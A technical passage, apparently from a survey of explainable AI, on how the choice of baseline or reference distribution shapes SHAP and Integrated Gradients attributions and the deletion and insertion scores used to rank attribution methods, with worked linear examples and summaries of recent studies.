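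*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example that shows the difference. Feature x₁ is an age band from 1 to 8, with all bands equally common, and x₂ is a life stage from 1 to 4, with each stage covering two neighbouring bands. The model is f = x₁, and the case to explain is (8, 4).

With marginal replacement, life stage gets zero because the model ignores it, and age band gets 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. With conditional replacement, the expected output is 4.5 when neither feature is known and 8 when the band is known. When only the life stage is known, the band must be 7 or 8, so the expected output is 7.5. Averaging over the two orders gives

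age band: ½ · [(8 − 4.5) + (8 − 7.5)] = 2,

life stage: ½ · [(7.5 − 4.5) + (8 − 8)] = 1.5.

| Model | Marginal | Conditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ (age band) | (3.5, 0) | (2, 1.5) | 3.5 |
| f = x₂ (life stage) | (0, 1.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 |

Both procedures start from the average output and end at f(x), so their attributions have the same sum, and a test on that sum cannot distinguish them. Conditional replacement uses a different distribution for each set of present features, so its attributions are not averages over single baselines, and the limit derived earlier does not apply to them.

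Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Supporters of marginal replacement can defend the zero for life stage because changing that feature never changes the output of f = x₁. An auditor checking whether a model uses someone's sex or age would also not want a correlated feature to share the credit. Supporters of conditional replacement object that marginal replacement combines age band 1 with life stage 4. No such person exists, and the training data did not determine how the model should treat one.

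Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, give a theoretical argument for each side. If two models agree on every input that can occur in the data, exact conditional replacement gives them the same attributions. Marginal replacement may give them different attributions, because it also runs the models on inputs that cannot occur.

The argument for marginal replacement concerns small changes in the input. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance and never exceeds B in size. With marginal replacement, the expected output for a set of known features also changes by at most L per unit. With conditional replacement, this bound rises to L + 2BM, where M limits how quickly the conditional distribution changes. For two standardised, normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M as 0.58 at a correlation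 of 0.5 and 5.0 at a correlation of 0.99. Near-duplicate features can therefore make conditional attributions much more sensitive to small input changes.

Conditional distributions also have to be estimated, and errors in the estimate carry over to the attributions. RelShap avoids some of this estimation by using known rules from the database. If age determines life stage, RelShap fills in the matching life stage whenever age is present, but it still draws age from the background when only life stage is present.

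Lee and colleagues tested this on an artificial loan model. When age and life stage match, the model's output depends only on whether age exceeds 50. For impossible combinations, the model adds a term that depends on life stage, and they gradually increased this term. The table gives the share of feature sets for which each method broke the rule linking age and life stage.

| Method | Rule broken |
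|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, marginal replacement | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap, which tries to stay near real data | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

As the extra term grew, Kernel SHAP gave life stage the larger attribution more often, while RelShap always gave it to age. Lee and colleagues treat age as the correct answer, and it is for anyone interested only in possible applicants. But the model responds to life stage in the impossible cases, so Kernel SHAP's answer is still true to the model.

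Standard estimators often create impossible combinations. On nine datasets, they broke at least one rule of this kind in about 64 to 74% of feature sets, depending on the estimator and the data. How much this changes the attributions depends on the model's outputs for those inputs.

### How much SHAP varies between background samples

Hwang and colleagues measured the sampling error on four tabular datasets. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every test case five times, each time with a new background of 100 rows, a size that SHAP's own tutorials often use. Five runs give ten pairs to compare. These are the results for Kernel SHAP with random backgrounds and the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables:

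| Dataset | Test cases | Cases where the five runs disagree on the top feature | Pairs of runs that disagree on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

The last dataset is about borrowers who may fall seriously behind on payments. It has ten features, and the runs could evaluate all 1,024 subsets of them, so the disagreement must come from the background rows. The top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 background rows and still in 19% with 1,600.

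On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows as the background reduced the disagreement to about zero. On German Credit, the top three features still differed in roughly 9 to 13% of pairs for the neural networks, even with all 790 training rows. These differences remain because, with 16 features, Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the subsets.

Attributions can be unstable even when the model's prediction is confident. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the attribution for the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and the feature's rank ranged from 2nd to 11th. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This case was unusual, since the median applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four runs.

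The changes in size were mostly small. Almost no pair of attribution vectors had a straight-line distance above the reference level that Hwang and colleagues derived from randomly generated attributions. Rankings change easily when several features have similar attributions, so a reader who uses only the top three features may see instability that the distance doesn't show.

Summarising the training data by 100 cluster centres made repeat runs agree much better. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the resulting attributions were about three to eight times as far from the full-data attributions as those from random samples were. The cluster centres form a different reference distribution, so runs can agree closely even when the centres approximate the original distribution poorly.

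In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) tested time-series models on one case from each of four datasets. They changed the background set ten times and compared the resulting attribution maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional maps. Of six methods, Kernel SHAP was the most sensitive to the background. Their own method, which groups related variables and stretches of time, produced maps with consistently high similarity.

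One case per dataset is little evidence, and the comparison favours grouped attributions. Kim and Park spread each group's attribution evenly over its cells before comparing maps, which hides any changes within a group. Their standard procedure also replaces absent values with the background average. The test therefore shows how the methods respond when one average baseline changes, but not how an average over many baselines behaves.

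Lee and colleagues are less concerned in *RelShap*. They consider the choice between the training data and the full dataset negligible when the two have similar distributions, and they expect substantial distortion only when the reference data are heavily skewed. This is plausible for large reference sets, where the averages will be close, but it does not apply to small samples. Hwang and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *RelShap*, drew all five backgrounds from the same training data, so the distributions matched by design. With 100 rows, the top feature still changed in 43% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit. A user can avoid this error by sampling more rows, but that does not correct for sampling from an unsuitable population.

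### When distant cases affect a local explanation

A broad reference distribution makes an explanation depend on how the model treats cases far from the input. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *VARSHAP* with two artificial datasets, each containing three groups of patients (1,000, 5,000 and 5,000 people). In the first dataset, the outcome was x₁ + 0.2x₂ for everyone. In the second, one of the large groups followed x₁ − 0.05x₁x₂ instead. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of the smallest group, where the rule was the same in both datasets.

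SHAP's attribution for x₂ was positive with the first dataset and negative with the second. Training errors do not explain this, because trained networks and models that applied the formulas exactly gave similar results. The experiment changed the model's behavior on inputs far from the patient's, not the choice of reference data. This change affected her explanation because the reference data included the distant group.

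Gajewski and colleagues call this an inherent flaw of SHAP. It is a flaw if the user wants to know what the model does for similar patients. But if she wants to know how this patient differs from all patients, the attributions should change when the model's outputs for many of the others change.

Their alternative, VARSHAP, varies the features around the input and measures how much the output's variance falls when a feature is held at its actual value. This avoids distant reference data but loses the direction of the effect. For a linear model, feature i gets −wᵢ² times the variance of the noise added to it. In the rent model, with standard deviations of 10 square metres and 1 kilometre, every flat gets −40,000 for area and −900 for distance, in squared euros. We can use these numbers to compare the features' local influence, but they don't add up to a difference in rent. The user must choose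 the width of the noise instead of a baseline.

### What the choice means for people who read the attributions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) tested whether different ways of replacing absent features affect people's decisions. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets about fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest attributions, then judged whether the case was a risk. The interface stayed the same while the Shapley formulation varied.

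The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as without an explanation. For clarity, a ratio of 1 means the average over all explanations. Joint-marginal replacement draws each absent feature separately, which also breaks the links among the absent features.

| Replacement for absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
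| Average | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual inputs | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Rows with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No formulation reliably made participants' decisions more accurate. Participants found joint-marginal attributions clearest and zero-baseline attributions most confusing. Conditional, counterfactual and average replacement clearly raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard as a warning sign of over-reliance on the model.

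The accuracy results don't rule out moderate effects. For the average baseline, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.55, which includes both noticeable harm and benefit.

The participants also did not always see the correct attributions for each definition, because the study used neural networks to approximate them within milliseconds. The networks identified the correct top feature in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, 80% for marginal replacement, 63% for conditional replacement and 53% for counterfactual inputs. Conditional replacement and counterfactual inputs, the two formulations that raised confidence most, thus had the charts that most often put the wrong feature first.

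## Baselines inside the scores that rank attribution methods

Studies with human participants are slow, so researchers usually rank attribution methods with automatic scores. The most common ones, deletion and insertion, remove or restore features in order of attribution and measure how the model's output changes. Each removed feature is replaced with some value, which acts as a second baseline. The tester chooses this value separately from the baseline used to compute the attributions, and the choice can determine which method ranks highest.

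### Deletion and insertion

A deletion score for one input takes four steps:

1. Sort the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Give the first feature its replacement value and run the model. With images, testers usually replace a group of pixels at a time.
3. Continue down the list, keeping the earlier replacements, until every feature has its replacement value.
4. Plot the output against the share of features replaced, and calculate the area under the curve.

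For deletion, a small area is better, because the output should fall quickly if the most important features are removed first. Insertion starts from an input of only replacement values and restores the real ones in the same order, so a large area is better. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual replacement values for images as black for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion. A paper that reports both scores may therefore have used two different replacement values.

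### A linear model with two winners

Take the model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ and the input (1, 2, 5), where the output is 12. Gradient × input gives the attributions (3, 4, 5), so it removes x₃ first. The plain gradient is (3, 2, 1), so it removes x₁ first. Suppose the average input is (0, 1, 4), and compare zero with these averages as replacement values:

| Replacement | Method | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Insertion score |
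|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Gradient × input | 12, 7, 3, 0 | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| Zero | Gradient | 12, 9, 5, 0 | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| Averages | Gradient × input | 12, 11, 9, 6 | 9.67 | 8.33 |
| Averages | Gradient | 12, 9, 7, 6 | 8.33 | 9.67 |

Gradient × input wins both tests when zero is the replacement value, and the gradient wins both when the averages are.

In any linear model, replacing feature i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). The best deletion order puts the largest drops first. If a smaller drop came directly before a larger one, swapping them would lower the output after the first of the two replacements and leave it unchanged at every other step. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley also give feature i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) when r is their baseline. In a linear model, the deletion score therefore favours attributions that use the replacement values as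 their baseline. In the example, Integrated Gradients with the averages as its baseline gives (3, 2, 1), which produces the winning order in the last row.

### Early tests and retraining

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) computed attributions for 1,000 correctly classified photographs from several baselines. It then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the average colour or blurred versions, and tracked the network's score for the correct label. Uniform noise and samples from the training data did better than most other baselines under both replacements. The blurred baseline did about as well as these two when the pixels were also replaced by blurring.

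This fits the linear result. A pixel that blurring barely changes gets little attribution with a blurred baseline, and replacing it with its blurred value barely changes the output. The article asked whether a uniform-noise baseline would do better if the test also replaced pixels with uniform noise, and left the experiment to future work.

It also tried removing a whole box around each attribution map's centre of mass, since neighbouring pixels reveal much about a missing one. All the baselines then scored about the same, only slightly above a random map. The object is usually near the centre of a photograph, so even a random map tends to place the box on it.

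A more general objection is that a partly replaced photograph is unlike the network's training images, so the output may fall either because important pixels are gone or because the image is unusual. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, which replaces the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy drops. The altered test images then resemble the data the new model was trained on.

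Scores based on retraining can be misleading when features are correlated. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to that feature. But after it is removed, the new model can learn to use the second and match the original's accuracy, which makes the correct attribution look worthless. ROAR measures what information remains in the data, rather than what the original model used.

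Retraining also does not guarantee a consistent ranking. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), ROAR can rank methods differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant features are removed first. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* introduced ROAD, an alternative that needs less computation. ROAD fills in removed pixels from their neighbours and adds noise, which makes it harder for a model to infer the label from the shape of the removed area. Its rankings still vary with the model, dataset and training length, according to the survey.

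### Back to the Baseline

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested the effect of the replacement value on a larger scale. They generated about 14,000 explanations for ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, and 6,000 for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both networks classified ImageNet photographs. For ResNet50V2 they used eleven replacements:

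- a single colour, which was zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median, or the photograph's own mean;
- random noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- the photograph's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- a version of the photograph with scrambled spatial frequencies, in either their strengths or their phases.

The deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement for both networks. The insertion ranking was much steadier for ResNet50V2 and somewhat less steady for the transformer.

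The steadier score is not necessarily the better one. Insertion starts from an image made up only of replacement values, and about 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. Most of the deletion score came from more realistic images. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly rewards methods that make the image resemble the training data again in a few steps. Such a ranking can stay the same under many replacements without measuring which pixels the network used for the original photograph.

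They also prove that, for linear models with zero as the replacement value, methods that order features by wᵢxᵢ get the best deletion score. These include gradient × input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and occlusion, which sets one feature to zero at a time and records the drop in the model's output.

Their second case adds noise between 0 and 1 to each feature instead of replacing it. They conclude that the gradient is optimal, but the proof has a sign error. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. With the weights (3, 2, 1), noise that averages ½ takes the output from 12 to 13.5, 14.5 and 15 if the feature with the largest weight is changed first, and to 12.5, 13.5 and 15 if the one with the smallest is. Lower outputs score better under deletion, so the gradient's order is the worst possible one. The broader conclusion still holds, because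 the best order in this case depends only on the weights, whereas it also depends on the input when features are replaced with zero.

#### Two requirements for a replacement

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information while keeping the image realistic as the network represents it. They measure information removal by how far the size of the network's raw class scores falls as the replacement covers more of the image. They measure realism by the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and that of the nearest training image.

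None of the existing replacements both removed information well and kept the image close to the training data. Those that removed more information moved the image farther from that data. Many removed less information than a person would expect. The network confidently labeled most images made entirely of replacement values, even though they would look blank to a person.

Filling the removed part of an image with a generative model keeps the image realistic but can restore the evidence the classifier relied on. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution map highlights the snow, the test removes it, and the generator paints new snow in its place. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the correct map gets a poor score. Picard and colleagues therefore want a replacement that depends on the classifier but not on the image.

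The proposed method computes an image for which the inputs to the network's last layer are all zero, so the class scores come only from that layer's biases. To keep the image natural, the method fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjusts only the phases. The resulting images differ greatly between networks. They removed more information than the existing replacements while staying closer to the training data.

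Part of that success follows from the design, since the procedure directly minimises the signal that produces the class scores. The optimisation may also stop short of the best solution. Even a replacement with a good trade-off can still favour some attribution methods over others. In a linear model, any fixed replacement image favours attributions that use it as their baseline.

### Combining the two removal orders

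Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, try to cancel the effect of the replacement. In one of their examples, Integrated Gradients ranks first of three methods when patches from other training images replace the most influential parts first. It ranks last when a generative model fills in the removed parts, or when patches from training images replace the least influential parts first.

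They compared 40 ways of removing parts of an image, which differed in what replaced the removed parts, the number and shape of the parts, and the model. For each one, they removed random parts and measured how well the network still recognised the original label. The replacement caused the most variation in this measure (0.188), followed by the number of parts (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape (0.037).

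Blücher and colleagues' score, symmetric relevance gain, is the area under the curve when the least influential parts are removed first minus the area when the most influential are removed first. The first area equals the insertion score, so the score is insertion minus deletion. A random order scores zero on average whatever replaces the removed parts, which eliminates one source of disagreement. They found consistent rankings across all 40 set-ups.

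Picard and colleagues repeated the test with ten replacements and twelve attribution methods on ResNet50V2, and found that the score was as unstable as the deletion and insertion scores. They suggest that the original test did not include replacements that remove a lot of information.

The linear example shows that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cannot solve the problem in general. With zero as the replacement, gradient × input scores 6.67 − 5.33 = 1.33 and the gradient scores −1.33. With the averages as the replacement, the signs are reversed. In any additive model, the insertion and deletion scores for a given order add up to f(x) + f(r), where r is the fully replaced input. Insertion minus deletion therefore ranks methods exactly as deletion alone does.

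### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. The attributions (3, 4, 5) and (103, 104, 105) get the same scores, although their totals are 12 and 312, so neither score can detect a wrong sum. Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which Walker and colleagues introduced, also takes the sizes into account:

1. Run an ordinary deletion or insertion test, and rescale the model's outputs to run between 0 and 1.
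2. At each step, calculate the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the features still present.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two curves as a penalty.
4. Add the area of the penalty to the deletion score, or subtract it from the insertion score, so that a mismatch always makes the result worse.

They describe the new score as 1.6 times more invariant to baseline changes. To test this, they replaced the usual black or blurred image with random values or the dataset's average, and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each score kept its ranking of three attribution maps. They used 5,000 images, two networks, and two datasets, ImageNet and a collection of aerial scenes. The table averages their published correlations over the eight combinations of replacement, dataset and network.

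| Test | Ordinary score | Magnitude Aligned Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Deletion | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The new score did better in all 24 comparisons, and the ratio of the overall averages is about 1.7, close to the stated 1.6. The 1.6 figure is a ratio of correlations, so it doesn't mean that scores change 1.6 times less. An average correlation of 0.48 still leaves a lot of disagreement, even though the three maps were chosen to look very different.

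Some of the improvement is also automatic, because the attribution shares in step 2 depend only on the sizes of the attributions once the order is known, so they stay the same when the replacement changes. They make the score steadier without adding information about the model. A score that used only these shares would be perfectly invariant, but it could not be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

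In the linear example, taking the sizes into account strengthens the preference for a matching baseline. With zero as the replacement, gradient × input has no penalty because its shares match the rescaled outputs exactly, while the gradient's shares are off by ¼ at both intermediate steps. With the averages as the replacement, the gradient has no penalty and the shares for gradient × input are off by ¼ at both steps. Which method scores better still depends on the replacement, and the gap between the two is wider than before.

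### Other ways to reduce the dependence

With some models, a tester can leave out part of the input without choosing a replacement value. In a vision transformer, for example, attention masking excludes a patch from the computation. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention masking with replacing patches by three fixed brightness values on breast MRI scans. With black patches, every method's deletion score was between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. With attention masking, the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.417, and the random order scored 0.512.

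A tester who used only black patches might have concluded that no method was better than chance. The top rank also switched between two methods, but this is weaker evidence because their confidence intervals overlapped. Using each scan's lowest brightness as the replacement value also separated every method from the random order.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse et al., 2024) trains the network on images with one missing patch, then deletes one patch at a time and compares the drops in output with the attributions. The results were consistent across replacement images, and the altered images resemble those the network was trained on. However, the test evaluates explanations of the newly trained network, and deleting one patch at a time misses redundancy. If either of two patches is enough to identify a dog, deleting one of them doesn't change the output.

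*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) scores an explanation relative to the other possible explanations. This puts scores from different replacements on a common scale, but changing the replacement can still reverse the ranking. In the linear example, removing x₃ first and x₁ last is the best of the six possible orders when the replacement is zero and the worst when the averages are used.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that the usual replacements often fail to separate real attribution methods from random maps. Its own score agreed much better with people's preferences in a user study, but those preferences are a doubtful standard for whether an explanation is true to the model. For example, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network that recognised digits from the brightness of a corner patch in each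 image. A simple edge detector produced the map that people would expect, while the correct map highlighted the corner.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. This is better than relying on one replacement, but an average can hide the fact that the methods' ranking changes with the replacement. In the linear example, both methods have an average deletion score of 7.5, although each scores clearly better than the other under one replacement.

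### Varying the two baselines separately

Because so many settings are open, a researcher can search for those that favour a preferred method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates this with seemingly innocent changes to the settings, and proposes ranking attribution methods across many settings instead of one. The software library Quantus warns users that one of its scores is likely to be sensitive to the replacement value. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, generate attributions from the evaluation scores themselves, so the score's replacement value becomes part of the attribution method.

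Matching the two baselines is reasonable when the user's question determines both. The tenant who compares a new flat with her present one should also test the attributions by substituting her present flat's values. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue more generally that testers must justify their choice of comparisons by the purpose of the explanation. They show that any two of three established criteria can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

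A claim that a method is robust to its baseline needs two separate experiments. In one, the tester changes the attribution baseline and keeps the replacement value fixed, which shows how much the explanation itself depends on the baseline. In the other, the tester keeps the attributions fixed and changes the replacement value, which shows how much the score depends on the test. The results for Integrated Gradients in the linear example form a grid of deletion scores:

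| Attribution baseline | Attributions | Replace with zero | Replace with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (3, 4, 5) | 5.33 | 9.67 |
| Averages | (3, 2, 1) | 6.67 | 8.33 |

Scores within a row differ only because of the test's baseline, and scores within a column differ only because of the attribution baseline. A tester who changed both baselines together would see only 5.33 and 8.33, the best possible score in each column. Integrated Gradients would look optimal both times, even though its ranking of the three features had reversed.

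## Which methods vary least when the baseline changes

A method can be called "robust to the baseline" because it uses no baseline, has one built into its formula, averages over many, or changes the path or the reference so that the choice of baseline matters less.

Plain gradients use no baseline, but they do not satisfy completeness. The formulas for gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation set the baseline, so the user cannot choose it, and recoding the data can change the attributions. Expected gradients and SHAP average over many baselines, so the user chooses a reference distribution instead of a single baseline.

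Methods that change the path or the reference are mostly variants of Integrated Gradients, and several date from 2026. They have the most ambitious goal, which is to vary less with the baseline while keeping completeness.

There is a limit to how steady a complete method can be. If it gives feature i the attribution aᵢ(b) from baseline b and aᵢ(c) from baseline c, then

|a₁(c) − a₁(b)| + … + |aₙ(c) − aₙ(b)| ≥ |f(b) − f(c)|,

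because the total has to change by f(b) − f(c) and the individual attributions have to absorb that change. In the climate experiment, for example, swapping the all-zero map for the average map of 2070–2100 must change the attributions by at least 18 °C in all, whatever the method. A better method can only reduce the change beyond this minimum. For equal-output baselines the minimum is zero, so they are the fairest test.

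### Guided and Spectral Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients moves all features from the baseline to the input at the same rate. Guided Integrated Gradients (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) chooses its path as it goes. At each step it moves only the features with the smallest gradients, to avoid regions where the gradient is large and erratic. The path still runs from b to x, so the method remains complete. But each step depends on the one before, so the steps can't run in parallel. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) measured about 32 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.6 for Integrated Gradients, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*.

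*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* fixes the order in advance, with large structures before fine detail:

1. Subtract the baseline from the input. For each colour channel, arrange the difference as a matrix with one entry per pixel.
2. Split the matrix into components with a singular value decomposition. Each component is a column pattern times a row pattern, multiplied by a strength σᵢ. The components add up to the full difference, and σ₁ is the largest strength.
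3. Let α run from 0 to 1 along the path. Component i starts to grow at α = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁) and reaches its full size after a further ω. The setting ω, the overlap, is normally 0.4.
4. At each of 200 points, add the current portions of all components to the baseline, and compute the gradient there.
5. Multiply each gradient by the movement to the next point, and add up the results for each pixel.

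Every component reaches its full size by α = 1, so the path ends at the input and the method is complete, apart from integration error. When ω = 1, all components grow together and the path is the straight line used by Integrated Gradients. The two methods also agree on a single row of features, because it has only one component.

A black baseline and an image of four pixels show what is different. The components have strengths 4 and 1:

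| Pixel | First component | Second component | Value in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3.2 | −0.2 | 3 |
| Top right | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The first component grows until α = 0.4, and the second grows between 0.45 and 0.85. The bottom-right pixel is black in both the baseline and the image, but along the spectral path it brightens to 0.8 and darkens again. Suppose the model multiplies the top-left pixel by the bottom-right one. Its output is 0 for both the baseline and the image, and Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to every pixel. The spectral path assigns 1.2 to the top-left pixel and −1.2 to the bottom-right one.

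The total is still correct, and the blind spot at the baseline value is gone. However, the black pixel's −1.2 comes from a brightness it has in neither image, and a user may not want to credit the pixel for that.

### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu keep the straight line and change how the credit for each step is divided. The "stability" in their title concerns small changes in the input, but the method bears on baselines too:

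1. Mark 200 points on the line from b to x.
2. At each point, compute the gradient gᵢ for every feature and the change δf in the output since the previous point.
3. Turn the gradients into weights, wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).
4. Give feature i the share wᵢ · δf.
5. Add up each feature's shares.

A low temperature τ concentrates the weights on the features with the largest gradients, and a high τ makes them nearly equal. The formula gives the most even (highest-entropy) weights that keep the weighted average of gᵢ² above a chosen threshold. Myana and colleagues found that τ = 3 worked well for several image networks.

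The method satisfies completeness more exactly than Integrated Gradients does. Its weights add up to 1 at every point, and the changes in output add up to f(x) − f(b), so the attributions have the right total even with a single step. The residual therefore can't be used to judge the quality of the attributions.

The method loses sensitivity because a feature that the model ignores has a gradient of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so the feature still gets a positive weight. For example, a model might compute x₁x₂ and ignore a third feature. With x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, a baseline of zero and τ = 3, the attributions are about 3.55, 1.54 and 0.92, so the unused feature gets 15% of the total.

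The weights also contain no xᵢ − bᵢ, so they don't depend on how far a feature has moved from the baseline. In the rent model the gradients are 20 for area and −30 for distance, with squares of 400 and 900. At τ = 3 practically all the weight falls on distance, which gets the whole 260-euro difference in rent between the new flat and the tenant's present one, although it accounts for only 60 euros. If the model takes distance in metres, the gradient becomes −0.03 and area gets the 260 euros instead. Every baseline flat with a rent of 620 euros leads to the same split, so the attributions don't vary among these baselines, but they are of no use to the tenant. The method is meant for images, where all features share a unit, so this example is far from its intended use, but it shows that attributions can be stable because a method ignores how much each feature changed.

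Myana and colleagues limit the effect of a small change in the input. Let L be the model's steepest slope, M the fastest rate at which its gradient changes, and D the distance between b and x. If the input moves by a small distance h, the attributions change by at most about

(L + ½MD) · h + L²MD · h/(2τ).

The same bound applies when the baseline moves by h, because one can follow the line from either end. The bound is not very informative for a large move, such as from a black image to a blurred photograph. Raising τ shrinks only the second term, and as τ grows without limit, the features' shares of the total become equal, which is one of the arbitrary rules that completeness permits.

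A variant multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient. On ResNet101, a convolutional network, it raised the overlap between the highlighted area and the pictured object from 0.16 to 0.25, but lowered the insertion score from 0.49 to 0.31. Its weights no longer add up to 1, so it does not satisfy completeness.

### FRInGe

With *FRInGe*, the user specifies the reference as a prediction and not as an image. The default is a prediction in which every class is equally likely, an idea it takes from Tan's work on maximum-entropy baselines. The method then searches for an image that produces this prediction:

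1. Run the network on the input x, and record the probability of each of the C classes.
2. Take the square roots of the probabilities. Their squares add up to 1, so they mark a point on a sphere. The uniform prediction, with 1/C for every class, marks another.
3. Divide the shortest arc between the two points into equal parts. This gives a series of intermediate predictions, from the network's actual one to complete indecision.
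4. Change the pixels so that the network's prediction moves towards the next one in the series. One limit restricts how far the prediction may move in a step, another restricts the pixels, and smoothing terms discourage speckled changes.
5. Repeat until the series ends. The last image reached serves as the baseline.
6. For each step, average the gradients of the class score before and after it, and multiply by the change in each pixel. Add up the results and reverse the sign, since the path ran from the input to the baseline.

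The attributions add up to the difference between the score for x and the score for the last image, apart from integration error. The mean error was 1.1% of the correct total for ResNet-18 and 1.4% for VGG-19, but 18.4% for ResNet-101, 20.8% for ResNet-152 and 41.7% for ResNet-50. Sundararajan and colleagues considered an error of up to 5% reasonable for Integrated Gradients.

The prediction for the last image can also fall short of the uniform target. For ResNet-50 without the limit on pixel changes, the final prediction was about as uncertain as an even split across 88 of the 1,000 classes. Adding the limit lowered the residual on all five networks but tended to leave the final prediction farther from uniform. Tuning the method by its residual would therefore tend to produce a worse reference.

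Two baseline images can both give a perfectly uniform prediction and still produce different totals, because class probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. If every score is 0 for one image and 5 for the other, the totals differ by 5.

The split between features isn't fixed either, because many images produce the same prediction and the settings determine which one the search finds. Suppose a model has two classes, with scores of x₁ + x₂ and 0, and the input is (3, 1). The classes are equally likely wherever x₁ + x₂ = 0. Without smoothing, a search that takes small steps down the slope reaches (1, −1), which gives attributions of (2, 2). Recording x₂ in a unit ten times smaller, so that its value is 10, changes the attributions to about (3.96, 0.04). With a baseline of zero, they are (3, 1) in both cases.

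Recoding can also affect the smoothing terms, because one of them depends on how rough the current image is. Adding a checkered pattern to every image and adjusting the network to cancel it leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the path the search takes. A constant shift has no such effect, except possibly at the image's edges.

FRInGe users choose several settings instead of a baseline image. In the paper's sweeps, the tuning score depended most on the pixel limit and the strength of the smoothing. FRInGe is also slow, taking 55 seconds per image on ResNet-18 and 319 on ResNet-152, compared with 2.9 and 15.3 seconds for Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

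The reference prediction can also be non-uniform, such as a tie between two classes. A tie would suit a user who asks why the network chose one label over another, but the reference must then match the question again.

### An explicit baseline for inner features

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) revises Integrated Gradients to explain a network's output using its internal features. The method runs the first part of the network on both the input and a baseline image, then applies Integrated Gradients to the rest of the network between the two sets of internal features. The attributions sum to f(x) − f(b) whichever layer the user splits the network at.

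They reject the advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero. Their example is an object detector, which returns the coordinates of a box around each object. The detector still returns boxes for a black image, and nothing pushes the boxes' coordinates towards zero. In their scheme the input alone determines the baseline. Any image is allowed, and their experiments use a black one.

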